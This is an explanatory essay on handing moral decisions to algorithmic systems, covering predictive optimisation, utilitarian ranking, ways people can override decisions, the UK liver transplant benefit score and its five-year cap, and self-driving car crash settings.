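# Delegating moral decisions to machine-learning systems, and when people may override them

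## Moral delegation, optimisation and the ways to override a decision

Moral delegation means letting a computer system settle a question whose answer depends on moral values as well as facts. In the United Kingdom, for instance, a formula ranks patients waiting for a donated liver. A statistician can estimate how long a given patient would live with a new liver, but no amount of data can determine whether the patient who would gain the most years should go ahead of the patient closest to death. That is a moral question, and the ranking settles it along with the factual one.

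Courts, insurers, child-protection agencies and ride-hailing companies now use software to make or shape decisions about people. Critics and defenders disagree about what society gains and loses by this, and about overrides. An override is any act that stops a system's output from settling a case, such as a judge setting aside a risk score, or a driver getting a person to review the decision after software has shut down his account.

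### How a decision system works

A decision system is software, usually built on a model fitted to past data, whose output decides or strongly shapes what happens to a person. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation. An agency can translate its existing eligibility rules into code. It can train a model to copy its staff's past judgements, as when software learns to mark essays from teachers' marks. Or it can use predictive optimisation, which means choosing an outcome of interest, having a computer find the patterns in old records that predict it, and basing decisions on the predictions. In predictive optimisation, the data largely determine how much each criterion counts, which people would otherwise have had to debate.

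Their example is college admissions. A traditional admissions office argues about how much achievement, character and special circumstances should matter, whereas one that uses predictive optimisation argues mostly about the target variable, the measurable outcome the model predicts. If the office picks the grade average a student will earn at college, engineers train a model on past students' records and run it on the applicants, and the office admits the highest scorers until the places run out.

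Kuppler and colleagues (2022) write this process as two functions in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*. The prediction step, φ, takes what the institution can observe about a person, v, and returns an estimate, ŷ, of something the institution cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. The decision step, θ, takes ŷ and returns d, which is 1 if the person gets the loan, the place or the treatment and 0 if not. If there are X places and the rule is a ranking, the X people with the highest ŷ get d = 1. The two steps can go wrong separately. A bank may have a defensible rule, such as lending to the people most likely to repay, but use a model that underestimates how often women repay. It could also use an accurate model with an indefensible rule.

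The target variable is often a stand-in for something harder to measure. An employer who wants personable sales staff may define a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales figures (Passi and Barocas, 2019, *Problem Formulation and Fairness*). The problem is worse in criminal courts, which would like to know who will reoffend. Their data record rearrest and reconviction, which cover only the crimes that the police know about (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025, *Safeguarding Autonomy*).

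The objective is the quantity a system is built to maximise or minimise. It is easy to confuse with the target variable. In the admissions example, the target variable is one applicant's grade average, while the objective is the total of predicted averages across everyone the college admits. Engineers also use an objective earlier, when they train the model to minimise its prediction errors, but a model that predicts very accurately can still serve a bad purpose.

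### Utilitarianism as a rule for choosing

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people ought to bring about the greatest total welfare, where welfare means how well individuals' lives go. It combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Only outcomes count, so breaking a promise is wrong only when it leads to a worse outcome. An outcome is good or bad only because of the welfare of the individuals in it. Everyone's welfare counts equally toward a single total. Because nobody knows outcomes in advance, the practical version uses expected welfare, which weights the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability.

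As a formula, the score of an option a is

W(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(s | a) × wᵢ(s)

Here s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the institution chooses a, and wᵢ(s) is the welfare of person i in that outcome. A utilitarian optimiser is a system that chooses the option with the largest W.

Take a clinic with one course of a drug and two patients (all the numbers are invented). Without the drug, Ana can expect to live six more years and Ben one. The drug would give Ana a 90% chance of ten further years, and Ben a 50% chance of twelve. If years of life serve as a crude measure of welfare, the sums are:

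- Treat Ana: (6 + 0.9 × 10) + 1 = 16 expected years.
- Treat Ben: 6 + (1 + 0.5 × 12) = 13 expected years.

The rule gives the drug to Ana. Ben's single year appears in both sums, so the arithmetic counts him, but treating Ana yields three more years in total. Many people would accept this result. Others would say that Ben is about to die and Ana is not, and that her extra years don't compensate him. Some philosophers go further and refuse to add up benefits across people.

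Moral disagreement is old and shows no sign of ending. Conitzer (2023), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, observes that logic and probability have precise mathematical frameworks that nearly everyone accepts, but moral reasoning does not. He notes that simple versions of utilitarianism might require a doctor to kill a patient with a minor illness so that several others could have the organs. Utilitarians mostly advise against calculating expected welfare before every act, because the calculation takes time and people get it wrong. They recommend following ordinary rules instead, such as keeping promises. Software greatly reduces the time but does much less to reduce the errors, so even a convinced utilitarian could have reasons to limit a utilitarian optimiser.

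### Where maximising and utilitarianism part company

A system that maximises a predicted score is often not utilitarian, most obviously when the score measures something other than welfare. Software that maximises an insurer's profit or a college's grades shares only its arithmetic with utilitarianism.

A less obvious problem is that predicting how someone will fare doesn't show how much a decision would change the outcome, which is what utilitarianism requires us to know. The admissions model above identifies applicants who would get high grades, but college may improve other applicants' lives more. Similarly, Barocas and colleagues point out that a police force that predicts crime accurately may simply observe more of it and make more arrests. To reduce crime, the force would need to estimate how much its patrols deter it, which requires experiments, whereas predictions can be made from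 old records.

A system that ranks people by the difference a good would make to them follows what Kuppler and colleagues call the efficiency principle, which they describe as a local version of consequentialism (the view that only outcomes count). They compare it with rival principles of equality, desert and need. In one of their illustrations, an institution has two units of a good for three candidates. A unit is predicted to raise A's outcome by two, B's by three and C's by four. Under the efficiency principle, B and C receive the units, for a total gain of seven. Under a principle of equal outcomes, the same predictions lead to A and C receiving them, for a total gain of six, which brings the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1) down from 0.24 to 0.05. A lottery would treat the candidates equally in another sense, by giving each a two-in-three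 chance of receiving a unit.

Designers can also alter an optimiser so that it doesn't simply add up benefits. They can give extra weight to people who are badly off. In the clinic, Ana's expected gain is nine years and Ben's is six, so any weight above 1.5 on Ben's gain gives him the drug. Designers can also add a constraint, such as a rule that no patient with less than two years to live goes untreated while a healthier one gets the drug. Under that constraint, Ben comes first even if Ana would gain fifty years. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) links this contrast to the one between utilitarian approaches, which balance one thing against another, and deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions and requires absolute boundaries.

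*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes how researchers often treat fairness in machine learning as an optimisation problem, with high predictive performance as the objective and a numerical fairness requirement as the constraint. Even with the constraint, such a system maximises predictive performance rather than anyone's welfare.

### Handing over the means and handing over the goal

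How much people give up depends on what they hand over. De Mul (2010), in *Moral Machines*, distinguishes three stages of delegation:

1. People build moral values and norms into the design of an artefact. A speed bump outside a school would be a simple case.
2. People delegate moral means to a machine: they fix the goal, and the machine works out how to reach it. The clinic would be here if its doctors had agreed to maximise years of life and left the sums to software.
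3. People delegate both means and goals. The clinic would reach this point if the doctors asked a system who ought to have the drug and took its answer, without having settled what the drug was supposed to achieve.

Means and goals can be hard to separate. Conitzer's example is kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and software finds the swaps. Even maximising the number of transplants is computationally hard, and Conitzer thinks it unclear whether that is the right objective, since age, other aspects of health or dependants might matter too. If a committee chose the final plan so that people made the moral decision, the software would still have to draw up a shortlist, because the number of feasible plans grows exponentially. It would need some measure of a good plan to do so, and the committee would choose only among the plans that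 measure had selected.

Some of Conitzer's reasons for delegating moral decisions to software are practical. In an emergency, a self-driving car must act before a person could decide, and an advertising platform makes far too many small decisions for people to take each one. He also argues that a policy fixed in advance is easier to check for bias than a series of private judgements, and that nobody can bribe software.

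Barocas and colleagues see a related benefit in having to name a target. They cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose hand-made rules put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents. The authorities may have intended this, but they rarely gave reasons for it in their deliberations. Naming a target would have forced them to make the choice explicit. The drawback is that an authority must then combine need, merit and everything else it cares about into a single number, which in practice seldom gets much debate.

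Despite these gains, delegation raises a worry about autonomy, in two senses. Personal autonomy is governing one's own life, which Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe as the ability "to make decisions on one's own" while staying true to one's own motives. A patient exercises it when choosing a treatment. Moral autonomy is the exercise of one's own moral judgement. This idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held, on their account, that people have control over their moral law as long as they act consistently with their own imperatives.

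A judge who had to follow a risk score would lose moral autonomy, but the defendant would have about as much say over his own life as before, because he was never going to choose the sentence.

De Mul holds that outsourcing moral agency does not necessarily undermine moral autonomy and may enhance it. One of Conitzer's imaginary cases suggests that the same could be true of personal autonomy. In it, an application holds back an email that its user writes after a late night of drinking. The user loses control for a few hours but perhaps gains some by the standards he would hold in the morning. Much depends on whether he chose the application. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues emphasise people's ability to decide when and in what form they give up autonomy. They warn of forced reliance, where people who refuse a system are excluded from something they need, and of passive reliance, where people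 trust a system too much or are too tired to check it. Design also matters. According to Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020), in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, engineers can build a system that leaves moral control with people, diminishes it or prevents it.

### Four forms of override

| Form | Who holds it | When it acts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | The professional or official who uses the system | After the output, before the decision takes effect | The person in that case |
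| Opting out | The person whom the system would judge | Before the decision | That person |
| Appeal | The person the decision affects, or someone acting for them | After the decision | Usually that person |
| Rule change | A legislature, regulator, hospital board or other collective body | Between decisions | Everyone the system judges from then on |

Overruling can conflict with some of the reasons for delegating. If a system is used because it acts faster than people can, nobody has time to overrule it. If it is used to prevent favouritism, an official who may overrule it at will can reintroduce it. Conitzer therefore considers a commitment never to overrule, but recognises that the system's mistakes would then stand. As a compromise, he tentatively suggests allowing overruling only when a supermajority of human judges agrees.

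Opting out works only if somebody else is available to decide. An opt-out is also easier to grant when the decision affects only one person. A patient can refuse a machine's diagnosis with little effect on anyone else, but one who declined to be ranked for an organ would still be competing with everyone in the ranking. European data-protection law contains something close to an opt-out, a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone.

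An appeal takes more work from the person who brings it, who has to know that a decision was made, learn enough about the reasons to dispute them, and find someone with the power to change the result. Bureaucracies have long offered procedures for this, but Barocas and colleagues argue that automated systems tend to weaken them. For example, a person can tell a loan officer that her credit file contains an error, but an online form may have no place to report it. Changing the rule affects the most people, though it may come too late for those whose cases have already closed.

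### Wrong facts and wrong values

People may want to override a decision because they think the system got the facts wrong or applied the wrong values. Ben's doctor might challenge the facts by showing that the drug has a 50% chance of working for Ana, not the 90% the model predicted. Her expected gain would then fall to five years, below Ben's six, and the clinic's own rule would give him the drug. Better data cannot resolve an objection to the values. Ben's family, for example, might accept every number and still say that the sickest patient should come first.

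Overruling and appeal suit factual objections, because the people involved in a case often know something that isn't in the database. Barocas and colleagues describe an assessor who was filling in a form to determine whether a sick person qualified for a state-provided caregiver. Under foot problems, the assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone reviewing the case by hand would have seen the mistake at once. But if a model makes the same mistake about a whole group of people, correcting it one appeal at a time is slow, and the model itself has to change.

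It is harder to say whether officials should overrule a decision on value grounds. If each judge or doctor substitutes personal values for the agreed rule, two people in the same position will get different results depending on who handles the file, and neither can plan around the rule. That is a good argument for sending value objections to whoever can change the rule for everyone. But nobody who writes a rule foresees every case, and discretion lets an official notice when applying the rule mechanically would defeat its purpose. The case for discretion seems strongest when the official is serving the rule's own aim, and weaker when the official simply prefers a different one.

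It can also be hard to tell from outside which kind of objection applies. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that an American healthcare system used to pick patients for a programme of extra care, and found that it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. The developers had used healthcare costs as the target variable, apparently as a stand-in for healthcare needs. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races, because of disparities in who seeks and receives care. The usual reading is that the developers made a factual mistake, which a better target would fix. Barocas and colleagues raise another possibility, that the healthcare system wanted to cut costs regardless of whose health would benefit. In that case the target suited the goal well enough, and patients had reason to object to the goal itself.

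## Livers for transplant in the United Kingdom: a ranking built to maximise survival

Many people whose livers fail will die without a transplant, and the United Kingdom has fewer usable donated livers than people who need them. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*, a press release from NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, runs the system that determines who is offered each liver.

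Until 2018 that system depended heavily on geography. Each donor hospital belonged to the zone of one transplant centre. That centre had the first offer of most of the hospital's donated livers and chose a recipient from its own patients, usually by how badly they needed a transplant. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to compare alternatives and find the scheme with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. If survival were counted only from the operation, a scheme could do well by picking the healthiest patients and leaving the sickest to die waiting.

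The group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which is how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. The National Liver Offering Scheme, which puts this into practice, began on 20 March 2018.

### How a liver reaches a patient

The scheme mainly covers livers from donors whose death doctors have confirmed by testing the brain stem. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped follow other rules. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) gives the order of offers for an adult donor:

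1. The agency's control room, Hub Operations, first looks for patients who come ahead of anyone with a score. Super-urgent patients, who may have only days to live, are at the front. After them come people with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer) and a few groups with the same priority, and then people who need another organ along with the liver.
2. If the liver is healthy enough for surgeons to split, Hub Operations offers the smaller left part to centres with children or very small adults on their lists.
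3. For the whole liver, or the part that remains, software picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it picks the list of people with "variant syndromes", less common conditions that the usual measures of liver failure capture badly. Those patients rank by waiting time.
4. On the main list, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms. It calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the others and, within rules about blood groups, sorts them from highest to lowest.
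5. Hub Operations offers the liver to the first patient's transplant centre, which has 45 minutes to reply. If the centre declines, the offer passes to the next name.

The score uses 16 facts about the patient. They include age, blood tests of liver and kidney function, previous abdominal surgery and, for people with cancer, the number and size of the tumours. Six more facts concern the donor, such as age, cause of death and diabetes. (*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 and seven, perhaps because it describes an earlier version.)

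Two statistical models turn these facts into predictions. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how they built both from national registry data. The first model, M1, predicts survival on the waiting list, and the second, M2, predicts survival after a transplant. Each produces a survival curve, S(t), which is the probability that the patient is still alive after t years. The area under the curve from now to year five is the time the patient can expect to live within those five years. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the two areas:

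TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_M2(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_M1(t) dt

Suppose M2 predicts that a patient will live 1,600 of the next 1,826 days with this liver, and M1 predicts 300 days without a transplant (both figures are invented). The patient's score is the difference, 1,300. Because M2 also depends on the donor, the same patient can have a different score for the next liver.

In effect, M1 measures need and M2 measures how well a transplant is likely to go. Allen and colleagues took patients whose records they hadn't used to build the models, and simulated who would have received livers if patients were ranked by M1 alone, by M2 alone or by the difference between them. For each rule, they compared deaths on the waiting list and total years of life with those under the actual allocation, and they chose the difference as the best rule.

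### What happened to deaths on the list

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows adults who joined the ordinary, non-urgent list before and after the change:

| Joined the list in | Had a transplant within a year | Died or left the list because their condition worsened within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2016/17 | 65–71% | 10–11% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% |
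| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% |

Allen and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the groups that designed and monitored the scheme, found a statistically significant fall in waiting-list deaths over its first two years, with no harm to survival after transplants. Covid-19 then disrupted transplants in 2020/21. Since then, patients have been less likely to receive a transplant within a year than before the scheme, but a slightly smaller share have died or become too ill for one. One would expect this if livers were going to people closer to death.

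The gain is much smaller over two years. By then, 12–14% of people who joined the waiting list before the scheme had died or deteriorated. The figure was 9% for people who joined in each of the scheme's first two years, but 11% for those who joined in 2021/22 and 12% for those who joined in 2022/23.

It's also hard to credit the score with all of the early improvement, because the country moved from regional to national sharing on the same day. That change would have helped very sick patients in zones with few donors under almost any sensible ranking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suggest that deaths may have fallen because of national sharing or because the score measures need better than the old method did.

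### The five-year cap

NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*. But the score counts only survival within the next five years, because the developers had no data for longer periods. Narayanan and colleagues call this gap between the target variable and the real aim a target-construct mismatch.

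Two invented patients, Maya (30) and Ken (64), show how much the cap can matter. All figures are expected years of life.

| | Maya | Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Gain with the cap | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Lifetime, without a transplant | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Lifetime, with a transplant | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27.0 | 13.3 |

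With the five-year cap, Ken gets the liver because his gain is almost twice Maya's, although her gain over a lifetime is twice his. The cap leaves out 25.7 of the years Maya could expect to live after a transplant, but only 9.6 of Ken's. It also limits her score, because she can expect to live 2.4 of the next five years without a transplant, so even a perfect one could add no more than 2.6.

Comparing Ken and Maya for a single liver leaves out the livers that will arrive later. If Ken gets this one, Maya has some time to wait for another, but if she gets it, he will probably die. Giving Ken the first liver might save both of them, so someone who cared only about total years of life would have a reason to give weight to urgency. That depends on how often suitable livers become available for Maya, and if younger patients keep losing out to newly listed patients like Ken, she may never get one.

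A patient group raised the problem through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It warned that the cap would undercount what younger patients stood to gain, and that young adults, unlike children, would have to compete directly with all other adults.

In 2024 researchers measured the strength of the effect by calculating scores for 1,808 people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed, adding synthetic data where they needed it. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard British measure of severity, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. Predicted survival with a transplant was nearly the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The difference in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older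 group and 861 for the younger.

Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while they were still too well to meet the normal criteria for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill first. These were modelled scores from one unit, so they don't show who received livers. But the researchers report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, and that death rates evened out across the age range. If older people die sooner than younger people with similar blood tests, the scheme favours them partly because their need is greater. The researchers caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions less accurate.

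Narayanan and colleagues put expected survival with a transplant at about four and a half of the five years for most groups of patients. When M2 is about the same for nearly everyone, subtracting M1 from it mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant. The designers had promoted the new system as one that would also take account of how well each transplant would go, but the five-year cap removed most of the influence of that factor.

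### Patients with cancer, and a patient who looked up her score

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, drew attention to a different fault, which affected people with liver cancer. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, M1 predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For most of the scheme's first three years, the score rarely directed a liver to anyone with cancer.

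The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sets of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The problem appeared only when researchers ran a simulated population through the models, because nobody could spot it by reading the formula for one group.

A reader's comment under their essay summarises two replies to the letter. In the first, Raj and colleagues said that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They added that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. In the second, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the urgency score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. The first reply gives a good reason for some people with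 cancer to wait, but it doesn't explain why a tumour should lengthen anyone's predicted life when everything else is equal.

The letter appeared in March 2023, but NHS Blood and Transplant had already re-estimated the models in October 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it made another change, so that being in hospital no longer affected the score of patients without cancer, but it kept the five-year cap.

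The ranking's effect on young adults became much better known through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023. Meredith found out by accident that a score would determine her chances of a transplant, and her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it. When she asked the NHS to explain, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease, had told patients in its notice *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* to expect a letter about the new system when it began, but the letter would not have helped anyone who joined the list later.

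Meredith learned how the score worked from a web app built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter. The score comes from regression formulas, which are far simpler than the language models that researchers have since asked to choose kidney recipients. Patients can enter their details in the app, try a different age and see how the score changes, without having to understand the formulas.

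### Maximising the wrong thing, or wrong to maximise

Many critics agree that donated livers should do as much good as possible, but object that the software maximises the wrong measure of good. Counting survival over a longer period would address that objection, if good data existed. Other critics think doing the most good is the wrong basis for choosing between patients.

If the scheme counted whole lifetimes, Maya would get the liver, even though she can expect to live three years without it and Ken only about eight months. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously that people are separate. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now for healthier years later, because the same person gets those years. Adding up welfare across a waiting list applies this reasoning across different people, but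 Ken gets nothing from Maya's 27 years.

This is a serious objection to utilitarianism in general, but it has less force in liver allocation. It is strongest when many small benefits to some people together outweigh a great loss to one. A whole liver goes to one person, so the total gain is largest when the liver goes to the patient who would gain the most. Even somebody who refuses to add up benefits across people could accept that choice. Split livers are different, because one donor can help two patients. For these, British policy uses a fixed priority instead of a sum. If a suitable child needs the left part, surgeons must split the liver, even when an adult needs the whole organ.

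Some critics appeal to what patients deserve. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients found the disadvantage to the young especially unfair, because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, whereas older patients more often had disease linked to drinking or other habits. This intuition is common but hard to turn into a rule. Many older patients never drank heavily, and Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how much to penalise drinkers. They regard this as part of the problem with automation, because formulas tend to leave out considerations that are hard to calculate.

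The patient group of 2015 argued instead that younger people haven't yet had the chance to live their lives. Philosophers and health economists often call this the "fair innings" argument. It usually favours the same patients as a lifetime count, but not always. A 25-year-old with a second serious illness might gain only six years from a transplant, while an otherwise healthy 55-year-old would gain 20. A lifetime count would then favour the older patient, despite the younger one's stronger fair innings claim.

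Defenders of the scheme reply that scarcity forces some such choice, whatever the method. Ranking by need alone has drawbacks too. After Germany adopted MELD, a sickest-first score, in 2006, the average score at which patients received a liver through the regular route rose from 25 to 34, and survival after transplants fell, according to *Benefit in liver transplantation*. This led German doctors to discuss whether allocation should also take account of capacity to benefit. Specialists still disagree, and *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that some are uneasy about basing treatment on predictions of what will happen after the operation.

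The reader who commented on Narayanan and colleagues' essay also pointed out that the old British rule was statistical. It used a severity score calculated from a few blood tests. Returning to it would change which patients were favoured, but their priority would still depend on a calculation.

The defenders' best argument may be that a ranking can include constraints, and the liver scheme already has several. Super-urgent patients are never ranked by benefit, and the random draw reserves a tenth of the livers that reach it for people with variant syndromes. Narayanan and colleagues suggest adding a constraint on age, so that recipients' ages roughly match what society considers fair. They also mention collecting better data or removing age from the formula, but they dislike the second option because removing a sensitive variable usually doesn't work well.

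The objection to the quantity being maximised seems stronger than the objection to maximising itself. Narayanan and colleagues make both, but the two fit together awkwardly. If the score mainly ranks people by how soon they would die, it is close to the sickest-first rule that many opponents of utilitarianism would choose. A five-year window is a reasonable choice for reducing deaths on the list but a poor one for gaining years of life, so how serious the cap is depends on which of these two aims matters more. The agency announced both aims together and left the formula to determine the balance between them. Narayanan and colleagues would accept a utilitarian rule chosen by a democratic process, but they object to adopting one for its ease of calculation.

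### Who can override the ranking

The *Financial Times* reported that doctors could not override the score and that patients had no appeals process. Both claims are partly right.

When Hub Operations offers a liver to a named patient, the transplant centre can accept it only for that patient. Surgeons therefore cannot claim the liver for another patient whom they believe the software has ranked too low. They can decline a liver they think is unsuitable, and it is then offered to the next person on the ranking. Surgeons often decline offers. In the scheme's first 90 months, excluding the first wave of Covid-19, Hub Operations offered 4,419 livers through the main scored list, and 2,389 of them went to a patient named in the ranking. One patient received 34 offers.

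Centres have more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant offers these livers to a centre, not a named patient, and the centre picks the recipient. They made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first 90 months. A doctor may therefore be able to help a young adult with a low score, but only with a liver that carries roughly twice the usual risk of failure. A surgeon with a super-urgent patient can also ask to take a liver out of turn, after talking to the surgeons whose patients rank higher. For about three months in 2020, because of Covid-19, the agency let centres use livers for any of their urgent patients instead of the one named in the offer.

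Doctors in Britain can also appeal to the National Appeals Panel, set up in 2011, on behalf of patients who don't meet the normal criteria for joining the waiting list. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and an appeal normally needs four votes to succeed. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128. It rejected 19, mostly for patients with cancers likely to return or spread, and doctors withdrew the other two.

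Approval puts a patient on the list but does not move them up it. The one partial exception is a successful appeal for super-urgent status, which gives the patient the same priority as everyone else in that group. The panel cannot raise the Transplant Benefit Score of a patient already on the ordinary list. The newspaper's claim was therefore accurate about the decision that troubled Meredith, but too broad as a description of the whole system. The high approval rate is also little evidence about the score, because the score did not exist for most of those ten years and the panel was answering a different question.

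American doctors can challenge the ranking itself. The United States allocates livers largely by medical urgency, which the MELD score estimates for adults and older children. A transplant programme can request an exception score when it believes the calculated score doesn't reflect how urgently a patient needs a liver, according to *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* from OPTN, the network that runs American organ allocation. A national board uses written guidance to approve or reject the request. This guidance can help whole groups, such as people who need several abdominal organs at once. OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance for Multivisceral Transplant Candidates* aims to improve their access to donors and reduce deaths among them.

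An exception score could correct a patient's ranking when the formula had missed something important about them. It would be a poor remedy for the five-year cap, which affects young adults as a group, because patients whose doctors were good at writing applications would benefit most.

Any appeal that moves one patient up the ranking moves another down. If a panel put Maya ahead of Ken, he would lose the liver without a chance to put his side, because he wouldn't know about the appeal. Admitting a patient to the list can also take a liver from someone else, though less visibly. Of the 118 adults whom the National Appeals Panel approved, 95 had a transplant, and each of those livers could probably have gone to another patient. The panel does not seem to have wasted these livers, since 90% of the recipients were alive five years later, compared with about 83% nationally for standard first transplants.

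Declining an offer is different because, if the surgeon is right that the liver doesn't suit the patient, nobody loses and the next person gains. The trade-off would ease if more livers were usable. NICE reports that 727 people donated livers after their hearts stopped in the year to March 2025, and that surgeons transplanted only 309 of them. A technique for keeping such livers supplied with oxygen might allow about 150 more transplants a year.

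### Changing the rule for everyone

The Liver Advisory Group, a committee of NHS Blood and Transplant that normally meets every six months, can change the score. The agency has formally reviewed the scheme, and the review had produced recommendations by November 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) records that its statisticians were then examining the effect the recommendations would have, and helping to introduce any changes needed so that no patients would be at a disadvantage. The summary doesn't list the recommendations or give a date for acting on them, so the future of the five-year cap was still open then. The policy in force from October 2025 continued to rank patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

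A similar dispute about hearts has gone further. In *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant* (2019), NHS Blood and Transplant reported that children waited more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent heart transplant. A child needs a heart of about the right size, and few children become donors. Older children can use some adult hearts, but the rules rank them behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. Rushton (2025), a statistician at the agency, found that children on the urgent list also had worse outcomes than adults on it.

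The agency then asked a working group to review the rule. NHS Blood and Transplant invited every adult and children's heart centre to send a representative, with a patient representative as an observer. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) recorded that the adult centres supported a change if it would give children fairer access. The group thought the public might want children to come first where the law allowed it. It believed that using age to allocate organs was lawful if there was a clinical reason, and gave the liver scheme as an example.

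On 2 December 2026 the agency announced that from the following week urgent children would have priority over adults for suitable adult hearts. The Pakistani newspaper report *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) says urgent children had been waiting about five times as long as urgent adults. The agency expects a third more children to receive hearts. Doctors, families and members of parliament had pressed for the change.

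This rule change was slow, coming more than seven years after the agency publicised the difference in waiting times. It does not increase the supply of adult hearts, so some adults will now wait longer for a heart.

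## Self-driving cars: who should choose the crash settings

The person who buys or hires a self-driving car could set its priorities, whereas patients waiting for a liver cannot choose the formula that ranks them. Suppose a car can either hit three pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger. A human driver would react by reflex, but people write a car's software in advance, so somebody has to decide how much the passenger's life counts against the lives outside. Philosophers treat such cases as versions of the trolley problem, a 1967 thought experiment in which Philippa Foot asked whether the driver of a runaway tram should steer away from five people and towards one.

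The carmaker, the state or the passenger could choose a self-driving car's crash settings. Carmakers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who choose which car to buy, but admitting that they do so is awkward. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* cites two magazine articles from 2016 that show this. *Car and Driver* reported that self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of pedestrians'. *Jalopnik* then reported that the company said its cars wouldn't run over pedestrians, because that would be illegal.

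### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) considers leaving the decision to the passenger. Its imaginary car has a knob with three settings. On "altruistic", the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On "impartial", it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. On "egoistic", it always saves its passengers. A parent could change the setting before a journey with a child on board and change it back afterwards. In De Mul's terms, the passenger still chooses the goal and delegates only the means.

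Real crashes involve probabilities, so the authors also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger gives his own life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the remainder. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the weight of the people at risk by their chance of dying and by their number, and it picks the manoeuvre with the lower result. These are some of their examples, with one passenger and one pedestrian:

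| Weight on passenger / pedestrian | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that going straight kills the pedestrian | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | goes straight |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | goes straight |

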